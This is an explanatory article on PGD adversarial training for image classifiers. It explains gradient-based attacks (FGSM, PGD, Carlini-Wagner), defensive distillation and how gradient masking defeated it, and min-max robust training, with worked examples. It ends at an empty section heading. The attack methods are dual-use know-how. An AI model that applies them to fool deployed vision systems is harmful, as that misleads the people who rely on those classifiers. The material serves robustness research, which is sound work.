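# PGD adversarial training and its use to make teachers for robust networks

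## Adversarial examples and teacher networks before 2017

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool. Someone who knows how a classifier works can often change its answer by altering a picture so slightly that a person would not notice. PGD adversarial training repeatedly runs this kind of attack on the training images and trains the network only on the altered copies. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set out the method. Networks that resist attack well tend to be large. Since 2019, researchers have used them as teachers, whose outputs guide the training of smaller networks, in the hope that some of the resistance carries over.

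Gradient attacks and teacher networks both existed before 2017. Researchers had also first tried using a teacher to make a network robust by then, but attacks defeated that defense about eight months later.

### Logits, loss and gradient

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, x, and returns one score for each class. Researchers call these scores logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

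$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. If one class's logit is 5 higher than another's, that class is about 148 times as probable.

Training uses the cross-entropy loss, $L(\theta, x, y) = -\log q_y$, where θ is the network's weights, to compare the probabilities with the true label y. The loss is 0 if the network gives the true class a probability of 1, and about 2.3 if it gives 0.1, as it would when guessing evenly among ten classes. Backpropagation computes how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. These rates form the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, thousands of times.

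Backpropagation can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. Each entry of this gradient describes how the loss would change if one pixel value increased slightly. Moving the pixels along the gradient, rather than against it as training does with the weights, increases the loss and can make the network misclassify the image even though its weights stay fixed.

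### The usual datasets and networks

Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton took from a larger set called 80 million tiny images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has 100 classes, so there are only 500 training images per class, and many of the classes look alike. Earlier work also relied on MNIST, a much easier set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits.

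Three network designs recur. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, counted their parameters (the adjustable weights) and the multiply-add operations that each needs to classify one image:

| Network | Parameters | Multiply-adds per image |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | about 46.2 million | about 13.3 billion |
| ResNet-18 | about 11.2 million | about 1.1 billion |
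| MobileNetV2 | about 2.3 million | about 187 million |

MobileNetV2 is designed for phones and other weak hardware. It has about 5% of the WideResNet's parameters and does about 1.4% of the arithmetic. These savings are the main reason to want a small network that inherits a large one's robustness.

### Adversarial examples and the one-step attack

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example". An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues found them through a slow numerical search for the nearest misclassified image. Many of these images also fooled other networks, including some with a different design or different training data, a property called transfer.

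A limit needs a ruler. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use: $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. They add that none of these matches human perception perfectly. Work on adversarial training has mostly settled on $L_\infty$, where the limit is a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε):

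$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Every pixel may change by up to ε, and in a colour image this limit applies separately to the red, green and blue values. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, meaning 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, or about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

A threat model states what the attacker may do, which the budget limits, and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's design and all its weights, and can therefore compute $\nabla_x L$ exactly. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the network's answers. Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access and call this conservative and realistic, because a black-box attacker can train a substitute network, attack it, and rely on the attack transferring to the original. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a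 targeted attack must produce a particular one.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The sign function keeps the direction of each slope but not its size, so the attack moves every pixel value by the whole budget in whichever direction raises the loss. It needs one backward pass through the network.

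Such a small perturbation can have a large effect because the changes to individual inputs add up. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs and each input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The effect therefore grows with n even though ε stays fixed. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an ε of 8/255 and an illustrative average weight size of 0.1 would move the sum by about 9.6. Random noise of the same size has very little effect because its contributions mostly cancel out.

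Goodfellow and colleagues made a strong network misclassify 89.4% of altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%, using a budget of 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, they got an error rate of 87.15% with a budget of 0.1, but they had first rescaled the images, so this budget is not directly comparable to 8/255.

They took this to mean that networks behave too much like straight lines. Later results count against this claim. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly and found that an image and its FGSM copy do not lie in the same linear region of the network, and that the network bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM still works, but because the network bends along the way, a single straight step is unlikely to be the best attack available. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in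 Computer Vision* (2018) cites a consistent result. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, FGSM's error rate stayed between about 63% and 69% as the budget grew sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 brightness steps. The PGD attack of 2017 instead takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each.

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on examples from their own attack, an early form of adversarial training. The loss weighted clean images and their FGSM copies equally, and they remade the copies continually as the network changed. Error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or higher. These figures measure resistance only to the one-step attack used in training. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%.

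### Knowledge distillation

Teacher networks come from a line of research unrelated to security. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to compress a large network, or an average of several, into one small enough to serve many users. They trained the small network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of the large one, the teacher. A teacher's full list of class probabilities for an image is called a soft label, while the single true class is called a hard label.

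Soft labels carry more information than hard ones. Hinton and colleagues point out that a good classifier may give an image of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) describes the idea geometrically. If several classes get high probabilities, the image probably lies close to a border between them, and the student learns where the border is.

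The trouble is that a well-trained teacher is nearly certain about almost everything, so the informative probabilities are too close to zero to affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits by a temperature T before the softmax:

$$q_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the logits for car, truck and frog are 10, 5 and 0. At temperature T = 1 the probabilities are 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. At T = 5 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order is the same, but the smaller probabilities are now large enough for the student to learn from. A spread-out prediction like this has higher entropy than a confident one.

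The student's loss measures its distance from the teacher by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero only if the two agree on every class. Cross-entropy against soft labels equals this divergence plus the entropy of the teacher's prediction. The student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so minimising one amounts to minimising the other, and papers use them interchangeably. The full loss usually adds a term for the true label:

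$$L_{KD} = \lambda\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\big(-\log q_y\big)$$

Here λ sets the weight of the teacher term relative to the hard-label term. The factor T² keeps the teacher's influence from shrinking as the temperature rises. With N classes, and with student logits $z_i$ and teacher logits $v_i$ both centred on zero, the gradient of the teacher term with respect to $z_i$ at high temperature is roughly $(z_i - v_i)/(NT^2)$ before multiplying by T². At high temperature, distillation therefore amounts to matching the teacher's logits.

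Hinton and colleagues trained a large teacher network that made 67 errors on the MNIST test digits. A smaller student network made 146 errors when trained alone and 74 when trained with the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, having learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits.

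### Defensive distillation and its failure

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) explored whether soft labels, which can pass on how a network generalises, could also make it less vulnerable to adversarial examples. They presented *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* at a security conference in 2016. Their method, defensive distillation, uses a teacher and a student of identical design because the aim is resistance, not compression. They trained the teacher on hard labels at a high temperature T, then trained the student, also at T, on the soft labels the teacher produced at that temperature. The student classifies new images at a temperature of 1.

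Their attack altered a few pixels by a large amount, and they ran it on 100 images from each dataset, targeting each of the nine wrong classes. Distillation at temperature T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM.

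Papernot and colleagues' explanation was that distillation makes the network's output less sensitive to changes in its input. For fixed logits, dividing by a larger T does shrink the gradient, and the measurements seemed to support the explanation. The average gradient was smaller than $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. But the analysis covered a network running at temperature T, and the finished student runs at temperature 1. Papernot and colleagues supposed that the network would remain smooth at temperature 1, and wrote that this step needed more formal analysis.

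In July 2016, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) pointed out that a network's logits do not stay fixed when it is trained at a high temperature. A network that must give confident answers after its logits are divided by 100 learns logits about 100 times larger. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the distilled network is run at temperature 1, without the division, a lead of 5 between two logits becomes a lead of 500. The losing class then gets a probability near $10^{-217}$, which a 32-bit number can only store as zero, so the loss and its gradient are exactly zero. Researchers call this gradient masking. The borders between classes are about as close to the image as before, but an attacker has no gradient to follow towards them.

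Carlini and Wagner repaired the original attack on distilled networks by dividing the logits by T again before computing the gradient and making two smaller changes. The repaired attack produced the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and needed to change more pixels. FGSM still failed on distilled networks even after they divided the logits by T, and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why.

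In their longer paper of August 2016 they avoided the softmax altogether. Their $L_2$ attack searches for a small change δ that minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$, where c is a constant that balances the two parts and

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The function f compares the logit of the target class t with the largest other logit, so its gradient is still nonzero where the probabilities have rounded to 0 and 1. The parameter κ sets how much the target logit must exceed the other. This attack and its $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ counterparts succeeded on every image tested, with and without distillation. The distillation temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with how far the $L_2$ attack had to move an image.

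On CIFAR-10, distillation did raise the average $L_\infty$ change that the attack needed to reach a random target class, from 0.013 to 0.023. This is a sizeable relative increase, but 0.023 is still within the budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) that later became standard.

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, with κ high enough that the network misclassified them with high confidence, and tested them on the distilled network. At κ = 40 nearly all of them transferred. Transfer to a second ordinary network needed only κ = 20, so distillation also made transfer slightly harder. From then on, new defences had to be tested against attacks designed specifically for them, and since 2020 researchers have commonly added AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks.

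The inventors of defensive distillation acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that newer attacks could evade the original method, and they proposed a variant. The deeper problem was that the teacher was an ordinary network with no robustness to pass on. In 2019, Goldblum and colleagues tested this with a stronger attack, 20-step PGD. Their ordinary ResNet-18 teacher classified 94.75% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and a ResNet-18 student distilled at a temperature of 30 classified 94.92% correctly, but both scored 0.0% under attack.

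## The projected gradient attack of 2017, step by step

The PGD attack that Goldblum and colleagues used starts at a random point close to the image and takes many small steps, each in a direction that raises the classifier's loss. Whenever a step changes a pixel by more than the budget allows, the attack moves that pixel back to the limit. Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as projected gradient descent on the negative loss, which is the same as gradient ascent on the loss.

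The attacker is looking for the allowed change δ that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Mądry and colleagues call this the inner problem because training a robust network also involves an outer problem, finding weights θ that keep this maximum low.

### The algorithm

The attacker needs the network's weights, the image x and its true label y, and chooses a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps K. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, both on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

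1. Add a random offset between −ε and +ε to every pixel value, and clip the results to the range 0 to 255.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value of the current image.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry in the gradient.
4. Move each pixel value by α in the direction of its sign.
5. If a pixel value is now more than ε from its original value, set it back to the edge of the budget.
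6. Clip all values to the range 0 to 255 again.
7. Go back to step 2 until K steps are complete.

In one line, with $x^t$ for the image after t steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. Under an $L_\infty$ budget the allowed set is a box, so projection clips each pixel value separately. The two clips in steps 5 and 6 can come in either order, because the original pixel value lies inside both ranges.

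The group's published attack program for CIFAR-10, *pgd_attack.py*, follows this order. It runs all K steps without checking whether the network already gives a wrong answer, and it returns the last image even if an earlier one had a higher loss. It doesn't round the altered values to the whole brightness levels that an ordinary image file requires. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so a 20-step attack takes about 20 times as much computation as FGSM.

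Most of this attack predates 2017. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM with a small step and clips the result to the budget each time. Each step moved a pixel by 1 brightness level, and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 10 for a budget of 8. This rule of thumb was meant to let pixels reach the edge of the budget without the experiments taking too much compute.

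*Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (2020) points out that PGD adds a random start to the iterative method. The iterative method begins at the original image and has no random steps, so it gives the same result every time. With a random start, an attacker who fails can try again from another point in the box and keep the most damaging result. Researchers call these extra runs restarts.

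### Why the attack uses only the sign

Close to the current image, the loss behaves almost like a flat slope. If $g_i$ is the gradient's entry for pixel value i, and $d_i$ is the change to that value, then

$$L(x + d) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i d_i$$

Under an $L_\infty$ limit, each $d_i$ can take any value between −α and +α, independently of the others. The sum $\sum_i g_i d_i$ is largest when every value moves the full distance in the direction of its slope, so $d_i = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, and the loss rises by about $\alpha \sum_i |g_i|$. This is steepest ascent under $L_\infty$. An $L_2$ limit caps the total length of the change, so moving one pixel leaves less room for the others, and the best direction is the gradient itself.

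Suppose the loss has slopes of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.02 with respect to three pixel values, and the step size is 2. The sign step changes the pixel values by +2, −2 and +2, for a predicted rise in the loss of 1.24. A step along the raw gradient, scaled so that its largest change is also 2, changes them by +2, −0.4 and +0.08, for a predicted rise of about 1.04. In a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, most of them with small slopes, the difference can be much larger.

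Mądry and colleagues give a more practical reason: sign steps make the step size easier to choose. The gradient may be tiny on an image that the network classifies with high confidence and large on one it classifies with low confidence, but a sign step moves each pixel by α in both cases, unless the gradient at that pixel is exactly zero.

A single large step is enough for some classifiers. Logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, scores an image as $w \cdot x + b$, so the gradient of the score is the same everywhere. Many small steps would therefore follow the same signs and end in the same corner of the box as one large step. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact in this case, meaning that no other allowed change can lower the score of the true class further. They trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate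 from 1.6% to 99%. A linear classifier with ten classes is harder to attack optimally, because one perturbation usually cannot line up with the weights of every class at once.

In a deep network the slope changes as the image moves, so the signs at the starting point may be wrong halfway across the box. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters on a normally trained wide residual network. It classified 95.2% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, 32.7% after FGSM, and only 4.1% after 7 steps of PGD with the same budget of 8. Adding a small random perturbation before a single FGSM step lowered accuracy to 25.1%, so most of the further drop under PGD came from the extra steps. They also found perturbations that raised the loss even though they pointed against the gradient at the original image overall. A single step from that image could not have found them.

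### A worked example with two pixels

Take a budget of 8, a step size of 2 and an image with only two pixels. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the offsets of the pixels from their original values, and let the loss, in arbitrary units, be

$$L = 10\,d_1 + d_2\,(d_1 - 7.5)$$

The slope for pixel one is $10 + d_2$, which is positive everywhere in the box, so the attack always pushes that pixel up. The slope for pixel two is $d_1 - 7.5$, which is negative until pixel one gets close to its limit and positive after that. The random start puts the pixels at +3 and −5.

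| After step | Sign for pixel one | Offset of pixel one | Sign for pixel two | Offset of pixel two | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | +3 | | −5 | 52.5 |
| 1 | + | +5 | − | −7 | 67.5 |
| 2 | + | +7 | − | −8 (clipped from −9) | 74 |
| 3 | + | +8 (clipped from +9) | − | −8 (clipped from −10) | 76 |
| 4 | + | +8 | + | −6 | 77 |
| 5 | + | +8 | + | −4 | 78 |
| 6 | + | +8 | + | −2 | 79 |
| 7 | + | +8 | + | 0 | 80 |
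| 8 | + | +8 | + | +2 | 81 |
| 9 | + | +8 | + | +4 | 82 |
| 10 | + | +8 | + | +6 | 83 |

Pixel one reaches +8 at step 3. By then pixel two is at −8, the wrong edge, and its gradient sign flips at step 4. It is back to 0 after 7 steps and at +6 after 10. One more step would put both pixels at +8, where the loss is 84, the highest value in the box. Crossing the box from edge to edge takes eight steps of 2, so a 7-step attack cannot fully undo an early mistake of this kind. FGSM does worse than the 7-step and 10-step attacks, because it reads the signs only at the original image, moves the pixels to +8 and −8, and stops at a loss of 76.

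Clipping to valid brightness values can also change the outcome. If pixel one originally had a brightness of 250, it could only rise to 255, an offset of +5. The slope for pixel two would then never turn positive, and the attack would correctly leave that pixel at −8.

A fixed step size can keep the attack from reaching the peak of the loss. If the loss in this example instead peaked when pixel two was at +5, the attack would step back and forth between +4 and +6 without ever landing on the peak. After the random start, sign steps and clipping allow each pixel only a finite number of positions, so a long enough run must return to an image it has already visited and repeat itself from there. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses this behaviour of the fixed step to cut computation without weakening the attack. The saving matters because, according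 to the paper, strong PGD attacks may need a limit of thousands of steps to measure robustness accurately.

### What 100,000 random starts showed

A network's loss can have many separate peaks inside the box, and a method that climbs from one starting point may stop on a low one. Earlier researchers had concluded that the inner problem was too hard to solve directly, so they treated the loss as linear. Mądry and colleagues tested how serious this difficulty was by running PGD repeatedly on the same images.

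"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" describes two experiments with PGD's random starting points. In the first, PGD attacked each image 20 times from different random points. The loss rose in much the same way in every run and levelled off after a few steps. In the second, larger experiment, PGD started from 100,000 random points around each of five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, and each run continued until its loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image fell in a narrow band, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary networks and networks trained against the attack, although the losses were much lower for the latter.

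The runs found different peaks. Any two of the final images were about as far apart as two random points in the box, which is roughly 41% of the distance between opposite corners, and their perturbations were nearly perpendicular. Along a straight line from one peak to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point in the box. The many peaks have almost the same height, so an attacker who has found one gains little by finding another. Mądry and colleagues compare this with the common belief that a network has many different settings of its weights with nearly equal training loss.

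Five images are a small sample, and the experiment covered only the group's own networks, but the early plateau has also appeared elsewhere. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing. The loss levelled off before the last step at both budgets tested, 0.1 and 0.2. However, adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracy had similar average loss curves. A plateau therefore indicates that the attack has stopped making progress but gives little information about how robust the network is.

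### The claim of a universal first-order adversary

From these results, Mądry and colleagues made a much broader conjecture, that any first-order attack "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". A first-order attack uses only gradients, not information about how they change. If the conjecture held, PGD would be a universal first-order adversary. A network that resisted PGD would resist every other first-order attack, so a defender would only have to train against PGD.

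"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compared robustness to first-order attacks, which rely on gradients, to modern cryptography, which promises security only against attackers who can do a feasible amount of work. Since nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients, the paper considered first-order attacks a reasonable stand-in for what a feasible attacker can do. It acknowledged that its experiments did not rule out isolated peaks with a much higher loss, and argued only that such peaks would be hard to find with gradients.

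If a share p of all starting points leads to a much higher peak, the chance that 100,000 random starts all miss it is $(1-p)^{100{,}000}$, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.00003. For the images tested, it is therefore unlikely that more than about 3 starting points in 100,000 lead to such a peak. But a region with a tiny share of the volume can still be wide in 3,072 dimensions. A smaller box with 99% of the width of the full box in every direction fills only about 4 parts in $10^{14}$ of its volume. Random starts would practically never land in the smaller box, so they would find a peak there only if the gradients outside led them in.

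Even small differences in height can matter. The classification is certainly correct when the true class has a probability above one half, which corresponds to a loss below about 0.69. If the peaks for an image lie close to the level at which the answer changes, some runs will fool the network and others with nearly equal losses will not.

Public leaderboards were a harder test of the conjecture. In the *MNIST challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the group released the weights of a network trained against PGD and invited attacks with a budget of 0.3. A single 100-step PGD run left accuracy at 92.52%, and 50 restarts lowered it to 89.62%. By May 2018, a first-order attack that used the difference between logits and chose the best target class for each image had lowered accuracy to 88.85%. The strongest attack on the list, from August 2021, left 88.00%. On the *CIFAR10 challenge*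 (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), 20-step PGD left accuracy at 47.04%, ten restarts left 45.21%, and another attack left 44.71% in August 2018.

Whether this counts against the conjecture depends on how "significantly" is read. Four years of attempts on MNIST improved on PGD with 50 restarts by only 1.62 points. The gap was 4.52 points against a single run, which is how researchers often use PGD. The conjecture holds up fairly well for these two networks if PGD is run with many restarts.

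Some later papers repeated this claim as an established result. *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* describes PGD as "shown to be the universal first-order adversary" and adds that a network trained on PGD examples is robust to any first-order attack. An attack with nearly the same name as that paper, submitted to the MNIST leaderboard in October 2019, reduced accuracy to 88.32%, 1.3 points lower than PGD with 50 restarts.

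The conjecture also depends on the attacker having usable gradients. When defensive distillation has masked the gradient completely, PGD on the ordinary cross-entropy loss never leaves its random starting point, but Carlini and Wagner's logit-based attack, which is also first-order, still succeeds. The choice of loss can therefore matter as much as how well the attacker optimizes it. The 2017 experiments did not include networks that mask their gradients.

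Exact solvers have found isolated peaks on small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses the fact that many networks consist of linear operations and units that are either on or off. Its solver represents each unit whose state is undecided as a variable that is 0 or 1 and searches the combinations. Given enough time, it either finds an adversarial example for an image or proves that none exists. The paper compares the solver with PGD on four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained for a different budget by a method that limits the worst-case loss.

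| Budget | Error rate under PGD | True worst-case error rate | Share of errors that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 20% |

On a small network trained with PGD, at a budget of 0.1, PGD found errors on 9.03% of the test images and the solver found them on 9.74%. PGD was much more likely to miss an image whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the budget. These results don't contradict the conjecture, since the solver is not a first-order attack, but they show that a network can withstand PGD on an image and still have an adversarial example within the budget.

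*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) examines one such image, a handwritten 8. PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts could not make the network misclassify it within a budget of 0.1, but an exact solver found a version that the network classified as a 2. A plot of the loss around the image suggested two reasons why PGD failed. The successful perturbations lay only in one corner of the plotted region, and steps of a fixed size can bounce between the edges without settling in the corner. The gradient also pointed towards a different side in much of the region.

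Exact methods still support the practical value of gradient attacks. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used formal verification to find the nearest adversarial example for images on small MNIST networks. Carlini and Wagner's attack often came within 6.6% to 13% of that distance. Training on PGD examples, the defence of Mądry and colleagues, moved the nearest adversarial example 423% further away on average. Gradient masking cannot explain this improvement, because the measurement does not depend on any gradient attack.

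## Training on the attack and the first robust networks, 2017

PGD looks for the most damaging change to an image while the network's weights stay fixed. Training a robust network means moving the weights so that even this change does little harm. Mądry and colleagues wrote both tasks as a single problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

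The inner problem is the maximum inside the brackets, which PGD searches for on each image. The outer problem is the minimum outside the brackets, which training searches for. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and labels from the distribution D, in practice the training set.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered images, without accounting for the other points in the box around each one. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) argue in the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* that adversarial examples are therefore unsurprising. The min-max objective trains for robustness directly, by minimising the average of the largest loss in each box. If the true maximum for an image is small enough, no allowed change to that image can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses. A low loss under PGD is weaker evidence of robustness, because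 PGD can miss the maximum.

Min-max problems of this kind go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. Two groups applied the idea to neural networks in 2015, but with one-step attacks. One of them, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on pixel values from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker with any budget above 0.5 can turn every image a uniform grey, so no classifier could really reach 70% at that budget.

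The objective also uses cross-entropy as a substitute for classification error. Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, gives an example with four classes in which the true class is dog. One altered image gets probabilities of 0.49 for dog and 0.51 for cat, so the network is wrong, with a loss of 0.71. Another gets 0.26 for dog and 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25 for the rest, so the network is right, with a loss of 1.35. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the second image, although the network classifies it correctly. In results that Cevher presents, however, replacing cross-entropy with a difference between logits in a ten-step training attack made little difference to peak robustness on CIFAR-10. Training with cross-entropy reached 44.4% and training with the logit difference 44.3%, under a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.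 Using 20 steps with the logit difference raised the figure to 45.3%.

### The training loop

PGD adversarial training (PGD-AT) alternates between the two problems, one batch at a time:

1. Take a batch of training images and their true labels.
2. Run PGD on every image in the batch, using the network's current weights and a new random start.
3. Compute the cross-entropy between the network's predictions on the attacked images and the true labels.
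4. Move the weights a small step against the gradient of this loss.
5. Discard the attacked images and go on to the next batch.

The attacked images have to be new each time because they exploit the weaknesses of the current weights, and step 4 changes those weights. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch, since each image gets a new random start the next time it is used.

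Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack. Each attack step takes about as much compute as a weight update, so training needs 8 passes through the network per batch with a 7-step attack and 41 with a 40-step attack, compared with one in ordinary training.

The training loss has no term for clean images. Earlier adversarial training usually mixed clean and altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues had weighted the two equally in 2014. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used batches of 32 images on ImageNet, altered 16 of them, and gave each altered image a weight of 0.3 relative to a clean one, so the altered images carried only about 23% of the total weight. Kurakin and colleagues mention that an earlier group had already replaced whole batches with altered images on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so training only on altered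 images predates 2017.

A network trained this way can still classify clean images, because the clean image lies inside the box and its loss cannot exceed the maximum that training lowers. But the network must classify every point in the box correctly, and this usually lowers its accuracy on clean images. Researchers are still working on this problem. Yi, Lai and Li (2026), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, call the unmodified method "standard adversarial training" and change it to improve clean accuracy. They estimate the surface on which natural images lie and measure how far each perturbation moves along it. The half of the batch with the smallest movement along the surface is used for training without perturbation.

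### Why the update works: Danskin's theorem

Step 4 treats the attacked image as a fixed training image. This needs justification because the worst perturbation can change when the weights change, and the gradient in step 4 does not include that effect.

Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, explains why it may not need to. If an image has exactly one worst perturbation δ*, then the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at δ*:

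$$\nabla_\theta \max_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

The reason is easiest to see when δ* is at a smooth peak of the loss inside the box. A small change in the weights shifts the peak slightly, but the loss is flat there, so the shift barely changes the maximum loss. Only the direct effect of the weights on the loss at δ* remains.

A toy loss with one weight θ and one pixel perturbed by δ is $L = \theta\delta - \delta^2/2$. The worst perturbation is δ = θ, which gives a worst-case loss of θ²/2. At θ = 3, the slope of this worst-case loss is 3. Differentiating L with respect to θ while holding δ fixed at 3 also gives 3. If the attack stops early, at δ = 2, the second calculation gives 2, which has the right sign but is too small.

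The theorem requires the set of perturbations to be closed and bounded, which the box is. It also requires the loss to be continuously differentiable in the weights and the worst perturbation to be found exactly. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither of these last two conditions holds for their networks.

Two common building blocks of networks violate the gradient condition. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. Max-pooling keeps only the largest of a group of values, so its slope jumps whenever two values tie for the largest. Mądry and colleagues argue that the points where these jumps happen have zero total volume, and that training will practically never land on one.

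The other failure, which is harder to dismiss, is that PGD finds a local peak that may not be the highest point in the box. They therefore consider a smaller region around the perturbation in which it is the highest point. Applied to that region, the theorem implies that the update lowers the loss on the adversarial example that PGD found, which is a weaker result than lowering the loss over the whole box. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise accepts that the theorem does not strictly apply, but that the training gives good robustness against the kind of attack used in training. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves a convergence guarantee for a variant of the method, provided that the attack comes within a set distance of the true maximum.

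### A mistake in the 2017 argument

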